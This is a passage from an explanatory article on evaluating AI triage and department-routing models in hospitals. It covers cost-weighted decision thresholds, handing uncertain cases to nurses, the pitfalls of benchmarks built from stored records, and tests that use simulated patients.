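With costs of 2 and 100, the threshold is 2/102, or about 2%. About 49 in 50 patients right at the threshold will not need emergency care. This follows directly from the costs and is not a fault in the model. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) used similar reasoning to derive thresholds for when to test and when to treat.

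The formula can also be used to work out how a given threshold weighs the two errors. A hospital that sends patients to emergency care only when the estimated probability of an emergency is above 10% is treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. Elkan points out that standard learning methods aim for accuracy, which in a choice between two options means a threshold of 50%, where a miss and a false alarm count as equally bad.

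### A less accurate model can be the better one

Suppose a hospital tests two models on 10,000 patients, of whom 200 need emergency care. Model A is 92% accurate and Model B is 88% accurate.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,200 | 8,800 |
| Missed emergencies | 60 | 10 |
| False emergencies | 0 | 500 |
| Wrong ordinary department | 740 | 690 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10 | 1,340 | 1,790 |
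| Total cost if a miss costs 19 | 1,880 | 1,880 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 100 | 6,740 | 2,690 |

If M is the penalty for a miss, Model A's total penalty is 60M + 740. Model B's is 10M + 500 × 2 + 690, or 10M + 1,690. Model B has the lower total when 50M is more than 950, which means M is more than 19.

The hospital's staff therefore don't need to agree on exactly how much worse a missed emergency is than a wrong booking. One doctor may say 50 times worse and another 500, but both should prefer Model B. Only someone who thinks a missed emergency is less bad than 19 wrong bookings should prefer the more accurate model. A fair test would also set each model's threshold using the same weights for these errors before comparing the models, since Model A's threshold for recommending emergency care may be too high.

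Real models differ in much the same way, and a ranking by accuracy would hide these differences. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of acuity triage, found that no model had the lowest rates of both under-triage and over-triage. Gemini 2.5 Pro under-triaged least but often over-triaged, while GPT-5-mini did the reverse. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 763 of the 786 errors were over-triage, and the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more.

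### Handing uncertain cases to a nurse

Instead of choosing a department for every patient, the program could abstain on the harder cases and pass them to a nurse. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the best rule for abstaining when all errors are equally bad. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and passing on a case carries a penalty of c, accepting the model's first suggestion has an expected penalty of 1 minus the probability that the suggestion is correct. The program should therefore abstain when that probability is 1 − c or lower, which is how *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states the rule.

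If a nurse's review costs a fifth as much as a routing error, the confidence cut-off for automatic routing is 0.8. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) arrives at the same cut-off for IT help desk requests, using a cost of 1 for human review and 5 for a wrong route.

Chow's rule in this form would not send the woman with the stomach ache for review. The model gives gastroenterology a probability of 0.90, which is above 0.8, so the program would book her in directly. A safer approach is to add the nurse to the cost matrix as an option. Suppose a review has a cost of 0.5 in that matrix and the nurse is always right. The program should then book a clinic directly when the probability of an emergency is below 0.5%, since 100 × 0.005 is 0.5. It should send the patient straight to emergency care when that probability is above 75%, since 2 × 0.25 is also 0.5, and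 ask the nurse about everyone in between.

Nurses also make mistakes. If the nurse misses one emergency in ten, a review costs 0.5 + 10p on average, and the upper limit for review falls from 75% to 12.5%. Above that point, the expected cost of a review, including missed emergencies, is higher than the expected cost of a false alarm. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes both the cost of review and the reviewer's error rate in its rule for handing cases to a human.

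The gain from each additional review also shrinks as the nurse does more. The next table uses invented figures for how many of Model A's 60 missed emergencies are among the cases it hands over. The nurse catches 90% of the emergencies handed over, raises no false alarms and spends three minutes on each case.

| Cases handed to the nurse | Model A's misses among them | Caught by the nurse | Misses left | Nurse's time |
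|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 hours |
| 1,000 | 40 | 36 | 24 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 50 | 45 | 15 | 150 hours |

The first 1,000 reviews prevent 36 misses, or one for every 28 reviews. The next 2,000 prevent only nine more, or one for every 222. If each review counts as 0.5 points and each miss as 100, these extra reviews add 1,000 points and remove 900, so they are worthwhile only if the nurse also corrects more than 100 wrong bookings. Ten of the 60 emergencies never reach the nurse because the model classified them as something else with high confidence.

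All of this depends on the model's probabilities being roughly right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when those probabilities contain errors, and recommends a separate threshold for each category. A hospital could, for example, require more confidence before booking gastroenterology than before booking dermatology. Charoenphakdee and colleagues avoid estimating exact probabilities by training a separate classifier for each category that predicts only whether that category's probability is above the cut-off.

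When a program's confidence is low, it can also ask the patient another question. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) treats asking as a separate action from passing the case to a clinician. A question takes the patient a few seconds and uses none of the nurse's time, so it makes sense to ask first if the answer could change the decision. Asking first makes less sense for a patient with crushing chest pain, who should call an ambulance.

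### Who sets the costs

The mathematics doesn't determine what the costs should be. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that they are usually unknown in practice, and developers often set them by their own judgement. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of language models for primary care in Nigeria, assigns a cost of 20 to treating a patient locally who needs immediate referral. The opposite error has a cost of 3, because needless referrals overwhelm the larger hospitals. For a choice between those two actions, the threshold is 3/23, or 13%. With the same ratio of costs in the two-model example, a miss would have a cost of about 13, and Model A would win.

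Some developers set the penalties for different errors less openly. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) describes a triage system that its developers optimised for a score made up of 85% accuracy and 15% recall for emergencies. This formula implicitly penalises a missed emergency more than other errors, by an amount that depends on how common emergencies are. If 2% of patients are emergencies, a miss lowers the score about ten times as much as any other error. If 10% are, it lowers the score less than three times as much.

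Telling a language model how much worse one kind of error is than another may not work either. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify 768 patients as at high or low risk of diabetes. They told the models how much worse one kind of error was than the other, using three different wordings. The models should have given more high-risk answers as the stated harm of a missed case rose, and fewer as the stated harm of a false alarm rose. Both happened in only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording. When the prompt didn't weigh the errors, the models still made a trade-off between them, and flagged between 51% and 72% of the patients who did not develop diabetes as high risk.

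The models were from the older Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, so newer ones may do better. But a hospital can avoid the problem by getting probabilities from the model and applying a penalty for each type of error in ordinary code, which is close to what Elkan recommends. Staff can then read, debate and change these penalties.

Clinicians and patients should help decide how much each type of error counts, because the people who set these weights are often not the people who bear the consequences. A hospital pays for the nurse's time, but the patient suffers if the program misses an emergency. A weighted error total also doesn't show which patients are affected, so two models could have the same total even if one concentrated its misses in a single group. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes an audit of 5.3 million visits to 21 American emergency departments,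 where staff under-triaged Black patients about 19% more often than white patients.

### Can one scale hold every harm?

Many people will object to weighing a wasted morning against a death. If a missed emergency counts 100 times as much as a wrong booking, preventing 101 wrong bookings justifies missing one more emergency. Most missed emergencies do not end in death, which makes this trade-off less shocking than it sounds. If one in 100 did and the others caused no harm, this weight would make that death equivalent to 10,000 wrong bookings. Anyone who finds that too low can give missed emergencies a higher weight.

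Any threshold implies a trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms, even if nobody chooses a number for it. However, giving all missed emergencies the same weight treats a lost testicle and a fatal aortic dissection as equally bad, so a model could score better by catching many milder emergencies while missing the deadliest ones. Separate weights for different emergencies would help, although a hospital may have too few cases of the rare ones to estimate how often a model misses them.

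Another approach is to set a minimum standard that a model must meet regardless of its performance on other measures. *PRISM-Consult* (2025), a design for passing cases to specialist models, requires a recall of at least 98% for life-threatening conditions. In the example above, Model A's recall for emergencies is 70% and Model B's is 95%, so both would fail. However, a minimum recall doesn't limit false alarms, so a program that sent everybody to emergency care would pass. The two methods work better together. The minimum rules out unsafe models, and expected cost can then be used to choose among the rest.

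### Why a newborn needs a different threshold

The same error can also be more serious for one patient than for another. Elkan gives the example of credit card fraud, where the cost of approving a fraudulent payment depends on its size. In medicine, the seriousness of a miss depends on how fast the patient could get worse and how much harm a delay would do.

Suppose an adult and a newborn both have a fever, and the model gives each a 1% chance of needing emergency care. If the harm of a missed emergency is scored at 100 for the adult, the threshold for emergency care is about 2%, so the program can book a clinic appointment. Waiting for tomorrow's clinic is much more dangerous for the newborn. If the harm is scored at 500 for the newborn, the threshold falls to 0.4%, and the same 1% chance is enough for emergency care.

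Some people would give a missed case in a newborn even more weight because a baby has more years of life to lose. This is a moral judgement, and a hospital that makes it should say so. A baby's inability to describe symptoms makes the probability harder to estimate but doesn't make a missed case any worse, so including it in the weight as well could count it twice.

A model's probabilities may be less reliable for babies. According to the medical news site ReachMD, a review of AI triage in paediatric emergency departments found that performance varied in infants and in children with complex chronic conditions. If a model was trained mostly on adults, a predicted risk of 1% may not correspond to the same actual risk in a newborn as in an adult. A red-flag rule for newborns with a fever avoids relying on that prediction.

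### How false alarms harm other patients

False alarms affect other patients too. In the audit that Basu describes, staff over-triaged 28.9% of patients and under-triaged 3.3%, and he argues that over-triage leads to unnecessary tests and longer waits for everyone else. *Association between boarding in the emergency department and in-hospital mortality* cites studies that link crowding with more deaths in hospital and slower treatment of heart attacks. Crowding may also harm patients who are less ill. Eidstø, Ylä-Mattila and colleagues (2023) report more deaths within ten days among them in *Emergency department crowding increases 10-day mortality for non-critical patients*.

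According to the boarding review, the main cause of crowding is boarding, in which patients whom the hospital has already agreed to admit wait in the emergency department for a bed. People who didn't need to come are therefore only part of the problem. Somebody with indigestion who goes home after an hour takes up space for far less time than a patient who waits all night on a trolley. But when a department is already full, each extra arrival probably does more harm than it would on a quiet morning.

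A fixed penalty of 2 can't reflect this, and it can lead to absurd advice. In the two-model example, sending all 10,000 patients to emergency care would give a total penalty of 9,800 × 2, or 19,600. Sending none would give 200 × 100, or 20,000. On these figures, sending everybody would be slightly better, but no emergency department could cope with them.

Even Model B's 500 false emergencies could be too many. At a hospital that routes 2,000 patients a day, they would mean 100 extra emergency arrivals daily. If crowding raised the penalty for each false alarm from 2 to 10, Model B would be better only when the penalty for a miss was above 99, and the threshold for urgent referral would rise from 2% to 9%.

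It is harder to decide whether a program should raise its threshold on busy days. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (1978) distinguishes decisions for an individual from decisions for a group, and notes that doctors have mostly used the theory for individuals. A higher threshold may protect the patients already waiting, but the advice given to a woman with chest pain would then depend on how many people arrived before her. It seems better to keep the threshold the same and let the emergency department's triage staff decide who goes first based on acuity, since they can examine her. A nurse could also catch some false alarms by phoning patients before they set out.

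The best estimate of this trade-off comes from a related field, emergency triage. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 studies of triage technology in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*. The AI models in their main analysis judge how ill emergency department patients are, not which hospital department they should go to. The researchers estimated that AI-assisted triage could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits, but also to 45 to 120 more false escalations.

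Even if the smallest benefit came with the most false alarms, there would be ten false alarms for each miss avoided. AI assistance would then be worthwhile if a miss were more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss counts as 100 and a false alarm as 2, a miss is 50 times as bad, so AI assistance would easily be worthwhile.

The figures are projections, however, and nobody observed these savings in a hospital. The researchers multiplied each model's published error rates by the share of patients who were critically ill. Where a study didn't give this share, they typically assumed 5% to 10%. The underlying research is also weak, as only one of the 14 prediction-model studies had a low risk of bias, and only two studies in the quantitative part of the review covered children alone.

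The trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms could be much worse among people booking clinics, where emergencies are probably rarer. Suppose a new model catches an extra 4% of emergencies and raises false alarms for an extra 1% of other patients. If 10% of patients have emergencies, the model catches 40 more emergencies per 10,000 patients and adds 90 false alarms, or about two for each extra emergency caught. If only 2% have emergencies, it catches eight more and adds 98 false alarms, or about 12 for each.

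## Tests on stored consultation records

The figures in a cost calculation, such as recall and false alarm rates, have to come from a test. The most common test of department routing uses records of past consultations. Developers hide the department in each record, have the model predict it from the rest of the text, and count how often the prediction matches.

Suppose a record reads "Female, 34. Itchy red patches on both elbows for two months. Dermatology." The developers delete the last word and give the model the rest, along with a list of departments. If the model answers "dermatology", that counts as a match, and "allergy" counts as an error.

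A large hospital already has hundreds of thousands of records with a department attached, so a routing model can be tested on them without collecting new data. The test is also safe, because a wrong prediction can't affect a visit that is already over. Xinhua Hospital's routing system was tested this way. However, the result depends as much on the records as on the model.

### The routing tasks in BRIDGE

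*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates 95 language models on 87 tasks drawn from 59 collections of real clinical text in nine languages. Two of the tasks test department routing. Both come from EHRQA, a Chinese dataset that combines more than 210,000 health records from a hospital in Zhejiang province with about three million online questions and doctors' answers.

The model takes the patient's basic information and chief complaint as input and outputs one department, with no explanation. The simpler task has seven options: internal medicine, surgery, paediatrics, obstetrics and gynaecology, infectious diseases, dermatology and venereology, and a department for the eyes, ears, nose, mouth and throat. The harder task has 29 subdepartments, such as urology, breast surgery and neonatology, and its reference label is the subdepartment of the doctor who later took the case.

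The newest scores are on *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), a public leaderboard from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital. Its maintainers last updated it in April 2026, when it covered 107 models. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the models near the top, both with no worked examples in the prompt and with five examples.

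| Model | 7 departments, no examples | 7 departments, five examples | 29 subdepartments, no examples | 29 subdepartments, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.5 | 66.7 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.6 | 66.0 | 61.8 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 62.4 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 67.5 | 66.1 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 67.6 | 65.6 | 60.5 | 61.1 |

Wu and colleagues refer to classification scores as accuracy, so even these models disagree with the label for about a third of patients. They are still far better than random guessing, which would score about 14 with seven departments and 3 with 29. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B scores roughly at that level (13.4 and 4.6).

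The scores are surprisingly close. DeepSeek-R1 is about 20 times the size of Gemma 4 31B, yet their scores with seven departments differ by only one point. Giving Gemma five examples raised its average over the whole benchmark from 46.7 to 54.9 but barely changed its routing scores. These models score only about five to seven points lower with 29 options than with seven, so fine distinctions, such as between kidney medicine and urology, probably account for a small part of the errors.

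When such different models all plateau at the same level, the most likely cause is the test. Some complaints may be too short to identify any department, and some labels may be wrong or may be only one of several reasonable answers. Wu and colleagues took the labels from the original data and did not have clinicians check them. The models could also share a weakness, which the scores alone can't rule out. Outsiders can't easily investigate either explanation, because the freely downloadable part of the benchmark, listed on the *BRIDGE-OPEN Leaderboard* (2025), omits both routing tasks.

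### What the department lists leave out

Neither list includes an emergency department. If a patient writes "crushing chest pain for an hour", a model can get full marks for choosing internal medicine, and it has no option for sending the patient to emergency care immediately. Even a perfect score therefore wouldn't show how often a model misses emergencies.

The list of 29 departments also omits cardiology and neurology, two of the specialties that often treat emergencies, where a mistake can be most dangerous. For the 58-year-old man with a tight chest, the nearest options are respiratory medicine and cardiothoracic surgery.

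Overlap between departments is another problem. Paediatrics takes patients by age, while the others mostly take them by organ or by method of treatment. A six-year-old with eczema fits both paediatrics and dermatology, and a boy with testicular torsion fits both paediatrics and surgery. The longer list has four paediatric subdepartments (internal medicine, surgery, psychiatry and neonatology), but the boy could still go to either urology or paediatric surgery.

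Hospitals settle such cases by local policy. One may send everyone under 14 to paediatrics first, while another lets parents book dermatology directly. A model that doesn't know the policy will lose points for reasons unrelated to medicine. If the policy is a simple age limit, a line of ordinary code can apply it more reliably than a language model.

### Higher scores on other tests

Some tests on stored text have produced far better results. In 2025, developers reported 96.26% accuracy for a version of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, that they had trained to choose among 16 departments. They used 80% of about 178,000 entries from a Chinese medical question-and-answer dataset for training and the other 20% for testing.

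Much of the gap between this figure and BRIDGE's 67 may come from training. The Gemma 2 model was trained on about 140,000 labelled questions from the same collection as the test questions, so it could learn that collection's patterns, including arbitrary ones. The BRIDGE models were given at most five examples.

It is also unclear what the 96.26% measures. The developers describe their measures as ROUGE and BLEU, which score how much a generated text overlaps with a reference text and can therefore give partial credit for a wrong department. For example, internal medicine is 内科 in Chinese and surgery is 外科, so a comparison by character would count half of a wrong answer as correct. If the 96.26% includes such credit, the true share of correct departments is lower.

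Xiao and colleagues trained a model on questions from one area of medicine, such as oncology, and tested it on another, such as internal medicine. Each task had 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples, so the model seems to have made a yes-or-no choice, in which guessing would score 50%. With only 20 labelled examples, the method reached 95.47%, but it scored 76.87% when trained on surgery questions and tested on oncology questions.

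Test records split evenly between positive and negative examples don't reflect the mix of patients at a booking desk. Suppose a classifier is right for 95% of the patients who belong in oncology and 95% of those who don't, and 100 of the next 2,000 patients belong there. It sends 95 of those 100 to oncology, but it also sends 95 of the other 1,900, so half the patients it sends to oncology don't belong there.

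*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested acuity triage by sorting messages according to what the patient should do: self-care, a routine appointment, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care. Unlike the tests described above, it let a model tell a patient to seek care immediately.

The scores were much lower. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5 with 12 examples in its prompt, had a macro-F1 of 0.475 on 300 messages and recognised 17 of the 26 emergencies. GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 0.404, but it put 62 of the 63 patients who needed emergency care or prompt review into one of those two groups. A hospital that cared most about missed emergencies might well prefer it. All six language models in the study were small or inexpensive, and stronger models may do better. But patients' messages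 often omit the severity or duration of a symptom, and a better model can't recover those missing details.

### When the label is wrong

A record shows which department the patient went to, which isn't always the right one. Nurses at the hospital in Hubei sent about 8% of adults with abdominal pain to the wrong one of two departments. If a hospital's records had the same error rate, 80 of 1,000 patients would be recorded under the wrong department. A model tested on those records would score 92% if it chose the right department for every patient, but 100% if it repeated all of the hospital's mistakes.

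Training on these records makes the problem worse, because the classifier learns to predict what the hospital did. If staff regularly send one kind of patient to the wrong department, the classifier will learn to do the same, and the test will miss the error because the prediction matches the label. Random mistakes are less harmful because they contain no pattern to learn, but they still lower a good model's score.

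One remedy is to take the label from the final diagnosis or the last department the patient visited. This corrects only the mistakes that somebody noticed. If a misdirected patient gave up and went to another hospital, the record keeps the wrong label. The final label can also depend on information that was missing from the patient's first message. If a man writes "tired for a month" and turns out to have leukaemia, the final label is haematology, but no sensible receptionist would have sent him there from that sentence alone.

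A fairer label is the department that experienced clinicians would choose from what the patient had written at the time. The clinicians should not see the recorded department, which could sway them, and they should be able to name more than one acceptable answer. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI systems in online consultations, partly follows this approach. Its scoring rules have a separate category for a department that differs from the recorded one but suits the patient and can do what the visit requires. It also scores urgency and safety separately. If the patient needs to be seen in person, a vague instruction to seek care only if things don't improve counts as no referral.

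Labels written by a language model need checking as well. Zhou and Li had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label their messages, and two researchers then reviewed the labels on the 300 test messages and changed 114 of them (38%). Clinicians did not settle the final labels, and the researchers may have kept some that they wouldn't have chosen without seeing the model's suggestion. Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranked first in the test, could have had a small advantage because it is from the same developer as the model that proposed the labels.

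### When the text gives away the answer

Doctors usually write records after the patient has reached a department, so a model tested on those records can pick the right department from clues that did not exist when the patient was booking. A cardiologist's note mentions exertion and a neurologist's mentions weakness on one side, because each doctor asked about it. The note may even contain the diagnosis or the name of an operation. This concern applies to the neurological records on which Wang, Gao and colleagues tested their system.

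Return visits are an extreme case. A record that reads "Review three months after cataract surgery" clearly belongs to ophthalmology, but that patient never needed help choosing a department. Suppose 40% of the test records are return visits, and a model routes 97% of these and 70% of the rest correctly. Its overall accuracy is 81%, but it is right for only 70% of new patients, who are the ones likely to use the tool.

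Patients' own words can also reveal the correct department. In one example from Xiao and colleagues' paper, someone asks which department to register with for epilepsy. The question already names the diagnosis, which makes it much easier to choose the correct department, neurology. In another, someone asks what to do about a child's fever, and the word "child" is enough to choose paediatrics. These are real questions and belong in a test, but a hospital should report results for them separately from results for messages such as "my arm keeps jerking", which describe only a symptom.

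It's fairly easy to keep later information out of the model's input. Zhou and Li used doctors' replies to find messages that might be urgent, but gave the models only the patients' messages. A hospital can do the same if it has saved what patients typed when booking. If it has only doctors' notes, it could ask some new patients to describe their problem before the visit and compare the model's accuracy on these descriptions with its accuracy on the notes.

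### When rare cases disappear in the average

Overall accuracy can hide a model's failures in small departments. If 12 of 10,000 test records belong to neonatology, a model that gets all 12 wrong loses only 0.12 percentage points of accuracy, even though newborns are among the patients for whom a mistake is most dangerous.

Average accuracy can also hide poor results in large departments. The system in *Collaborative Medical Triage under Uncertainty* had an average accuracy of 64.9%, but it was right for 83.2% of internal medicine patients and only 30.0% of paediatric ones. The paper attributes the poor result to the complexity of paediatrics, though overlap with other departments could explain part of it. A shortage of examples is an unlikely explanation, because the paper describes both departments as having many cases.

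Macro-F1 gives small groups more weight, but it can't make up for a lack of cases. In Zhou and Li's test, 144 of the 300 messages belonged to self-care, so a program that told everybody to stay at home would be 48% accurate. Its macro-F1 would be 0.16, a suitably low score for a useless program. But the F1 score for emergencies is still based on only 26 people. Claude Haiku 4.5's recall of 65% has a confidence interval from 46% to 85%, so a hospital can't tell whether the model misses 15% of emergencies or more than half.

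In the same test, none of the four leading language models placed an emergency two or more levels too low. Zhou and Li report this error rate as zero, with a confidence interval from zero to zero, which is too reassuring for such a small sample. They calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing new samples from the cases they already had. Because the error never occurred in those cases, it could not appear in the new samples either, so the interval has no width. A standard calculation for zero errors in 26 cases allows a true rate of up to about 11%. Zhou and Li also warn that the zero does not guarantee safety.

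The researchers had already searched for words that suggest an emergency, to find more of these cases. This is a sensible way to collect rare cases, but it favors patients who describe their emergency clearly. A search for "severe chest pain" can miss the patient who writes "bad indigestion, arm feels odd". The measured recall may therefore overstate how well the model identifies patients like this one, whom a hospital most needs to catch.

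### When the model has seen the test

The same case should not appear in both the training set and the test set, but this happens easily if developers split records at random. Suppose a woman with psoriasis visits dermatology every month and her doctor copies the previous note each time. If ten of her notes are in the training set and two are in the test set, the model can get those two right by matching them to the other ten, without learning anything that would help with a new patient's rash.

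Developers can avoid this by keeping all of a patient's records in either the training set or the test set and removing near-identical texts. Training on older records and testing on later ones is better still, because it resembles real use and shows whether the model stays accurate when a new clinic opens or a flu season begins. However, developers shouldn't remove every repeated phrase, because many patients will type "toothache", and a test without those repeats would be harder than real use.

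Large language models are also harder to test because developers train them on vast amounts of public text. That text may include questions from a health website, together with the department headings under which they appeared. Wu and colleagues checked BRIDGE for this kind of contamination and found that most of its tasks did not appear to have been in the models' training data, though any given task could still be contaminated. A hospital's private records are less likely to be contaminated, provided that the hospital has not already used them to train the model.

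### When the department list belongs to another hospital

Hospitals divide up their departments so differently that a model's score on one list of departments is a poor guide to its performance on another. For example, different hospitals could reasonably send a man who wants a hepatitis B check-up to hepatology, gastroenterology or "other infectious diseases", all of which are on BRIDGE's list. A model trained on one hospital's choice may be wrong at another, even if it interprets the complaint correctly.

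Developers can also raise a score just by merging departments. According to the error rates in *Collaborative Medical Triage under Uncertainty*, its system named both the right main department and the right subspecialty in about 74% of cases. Scored on the main department alone, the same answers would have been about 90% accurate. Both figures are correct, but if a hospital has separate clinics for headache and epilepsy, the lower one is what matters to patients, because they have to book a particular clinic.

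A hospital therefore has to rerun the test with its own departments, including any that the original developers left out. It should also decide what counts as correct when two of its clinics treat the same condition. It could avoid retraining a classifier by using a table to convert the old departments into its own, but the table can't add distinctions that the classifier doesn't make. For example, if the classifier's only surgical category is "surgery", the table can't identify which of those patients need the vascular clinic.

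### What old records are good for

Leaked answers and duplicate records make a model's score too high, while random label errors and overlapping departments can make a good model's score too low. A hospital therefore can't correct the score just by subtracting a few points.

Comparing models on the same records is safer than relying on their absolute scores. A model that does much worse than another probably has a flaw, and Llama 3.2 1B's near-random results on BRIDGE are reason enough to drop it. A one-point gap between two leading models is a poor basis for choosing between them. Wu and colleagues recommend BRIDGE only as a starting point for selecting models, before more rigorous tests for a particular use.

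Stored records are also useful after launch, because a hospital can rerun the test on a fixed set of them whenever a supplier updates the model or somebody edits the prompt. Even small edits to a prompt can change accuracy. Xiao and colleagues tried four hand-written templates for the same task that differed only in where they put the patient's text and how they asked for the label, and accuracy ranged from 62% to 80%. A rerun would catch a drop like that before it affected patients.

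The best use of an archive may be to search it for rare emergencies. A hospital may treat only a handful of boys with testicular torsion each year, but it could find several dozen in ten years of records. Searching by final diagnosis includes boys who first went to the wrong department. The hospital can then give the model only the earliest description of each boy's symptoms, with emergency care among its options. If the model sends many of these boys to a routine gastroenterology appointment, the hospital has strong evidence of a dangerous fault, whatever the model's overall accuracy. A good result would be weaker evidence of safety, because the archive leaves out boys who never came back.

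A hospital can also use stored records to test, at no risk, rules for when a model should abstain. Zhou and Li simulated a rule that accepts a label when two models agree and sends the message to a person when they don't. With Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the rule sent 36% of messages to a person, but when the models agreed, they were right only 60% of the time. When any of the tested pairs agreed that a patient needed review within 24 to 48 hours, they were right only about a quarter of the time.

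A model tested on stored records can't get answers to follow-up questions. If a record contains only "stomach ache since last night", the model can't find out whether the pain has moved or whether the patient is pregnant. A system designed to ask such questions may do better with a live patient than its score on old text suggests, or it may do worse if it asks the wrong ones or the patient misunderstands them. Liu and colleagues' outpatient referral benchmark lets the model ask questions, but this requires a person or a program to play the patient.

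## Tests with written cases and simulated patients

Researchers test routing models on written cases, or vignettes, which are short descriptions of a patient with an agreed right answer. To test a system that asks questions, they can give a language model the facts of a case and have it reply as the patient would. With either method, researchers can include as many rare emergencies as they like and change one detail of a case to see whether the advice changes.

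### The outpatient referral benchmark

Liu and colleagues built one of the most detailed tests of department routing. In the static test, a model reads a finished conversation between a real patient and an AI doctor, then names one of 35 departments. The conversations took place on an online referral service between August and October 2024. GPT-4o tidied the wording, two physicians checked the results, and the researchers kept 612 of 1,000 conversations.

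In the dynamic test, the model has to ask its own questions. GPT-4o selected 2,000 clear and complete medical records from a public website. Two physicians assigned each record to a department, using a large hospital's list of 45 and a smaller hospital's list of 25, and the researchers kept the 860 records on which the physicians agreed. GPT-4o then played each patient. The model under test named a department after the opening message and again after each of five questions.

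The table shows top-1 accuracy. The model scores for simulated patients are for the list of 45 departments.

| | Finished conversation | Simulated patient, no questions yet | Simulated patient, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 87.2% | – | 82.1% |
| Nurses | 85.1% | – | 69.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.4% | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5 | 79.7% | 65.8% | 73.1% |
| o1 | 77.9% | 64.1% | 70.0% |
| BERT | 76.0% | – | – |
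| DeepSeek V2.5 | 75.4% | 62.1% | 40.6% |
| Laypeople | 55.2% | – | 37.1% |

BERT did well for a model from 2018, but it had the advantage of being trained on conversations from the same collection, while the language models in the table were given at most a few examples. BERT was right only 8% of the time after training on 50 conversations, and 76% after training on 400. GPT-4o scored about 76% with 50 examples in its prompt. A hospital with few labelled conversations should therefore start with a language model, but one with several hundred might do as well with a much smaller and cheaper program. BERT's test set contained only about 120 conversations, so its score could be off by seven or eight points in either direction, and its gap with GPT-5 could be due to chance.

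Here too, results were poor in small departments despite a higher average. GPT-4o chose the right department in 74% of the finished conversations, but its macro-F1, which gives every department equal weight, was only 0.44.

The reference labels may also favour language models. In the sample conversation that Liu and colleagues gave their physicians, the AI doctor recommends an ear, nose and throat specialist, and the physicians judge whether that department fits. If the other labels were made the same way, a language model proposed them and the physicians only approved them, which raises the same concern as Zhou and Li's labels.

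### Do more questions help?

Five questions raised GPT-5's accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, which means it chose the correct department for about 63 more of the 860 patients. But nine of the 22 language models were less accurate after five questions than before any, and DeepSeek V2.5 lost more than 21 points. Some of these losses may be formatting errors, because the prompt required the exact name of a department on the list. BianQue-2, a small medical model, finished at 0%, while random guessing would score about 2%.

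The benefit of asking questions also depended on which model played the patient. When GPT-4o played the patient as well as being tested, five questions added 5.5 points on one department list and 4.2 on the other. With DeepSeek as the patient, GPT-4o gained only 2.1 and 0.7 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the choice of simulator makes little difference, since the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. The stable ranking is reassuring for a hospital choosing between models, but less so for one that wants to know how much the questions help. The researchers did not repeat GPT-5's test with DeepSeek as the patient.

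### What a question is worth

Liu and colleagues measure a question's value by its information gain, or how much the answer reduces the entropy (spread) of the probabilities over departments. A model can use this measure to choose between questions.

Suppose a woman writes "the room keeps spinning", and a model gives a probability of 0.5 each to neurology and to ear, nose and throat, an entropy of 1 bit. The model could ask whether rolling over in bed brings the spinning on. If a yes would raise ear, nose and throat to 0.9 and a no would raise neurology to 0.9, the entropy would fall to 0.47 bits either way, a gain of 0.53 bits. Asking how long she has had the problem might move the probabilities only to 0.6 and 0.4, a gain of 0.03 bits, so the question about rolling over is better.

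However, information gain measures how much more certain the model becomes, even of a wrong answer. If the woman says yes but is having a stroke, the information gain is still 0.53 bits, although the model now gives the right department a lower probability.

To estimate entropy in the benchmark, a language model scores every department on seven kinds of evidence, such as fit with the chief complaint and the presence of warning signs. A softmax converts the total scores into probabilities, and the calculation drops the least likely departments. Nearly all the published entropies are natural logarithms of whole numbers, as one would expect if the remaining departments had equal probabilities, so in effect they measure only how many departments remain. For example, GPT-5's entropy on the longer list falls from 3.47 (ln 32) to 1.61 (ln 5).

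Liu and colleagues argue that good questions matter more than rapid narrowing. They say that GPT-3.5's entropy fell sharply without much benefit, while GPT-5 improved with smaller changes in entropy. Their figures for the longer list don't support this contrast, since GPT-5 went from 32 candidates to five while GPT-3.5 went from 38 to 15. The chart behind the argument rescales each model's results to fill the same range, so it can't show which model narrowed the list more.

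Models that narrowed their choice of departments also tended to become more accurate. On the longer list, the entropy of eight models fell by more than 1, and all eight were more accurate after five questions. Nine of the other 13 models with published entropies became less accurate. This doesn't prove that narrowing improves accuracy, because a better model may do both. Qwen3 cut its list from 35 departments to six, but its accuracy barely moved from 67.2%.

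### Are models worse than nurses?

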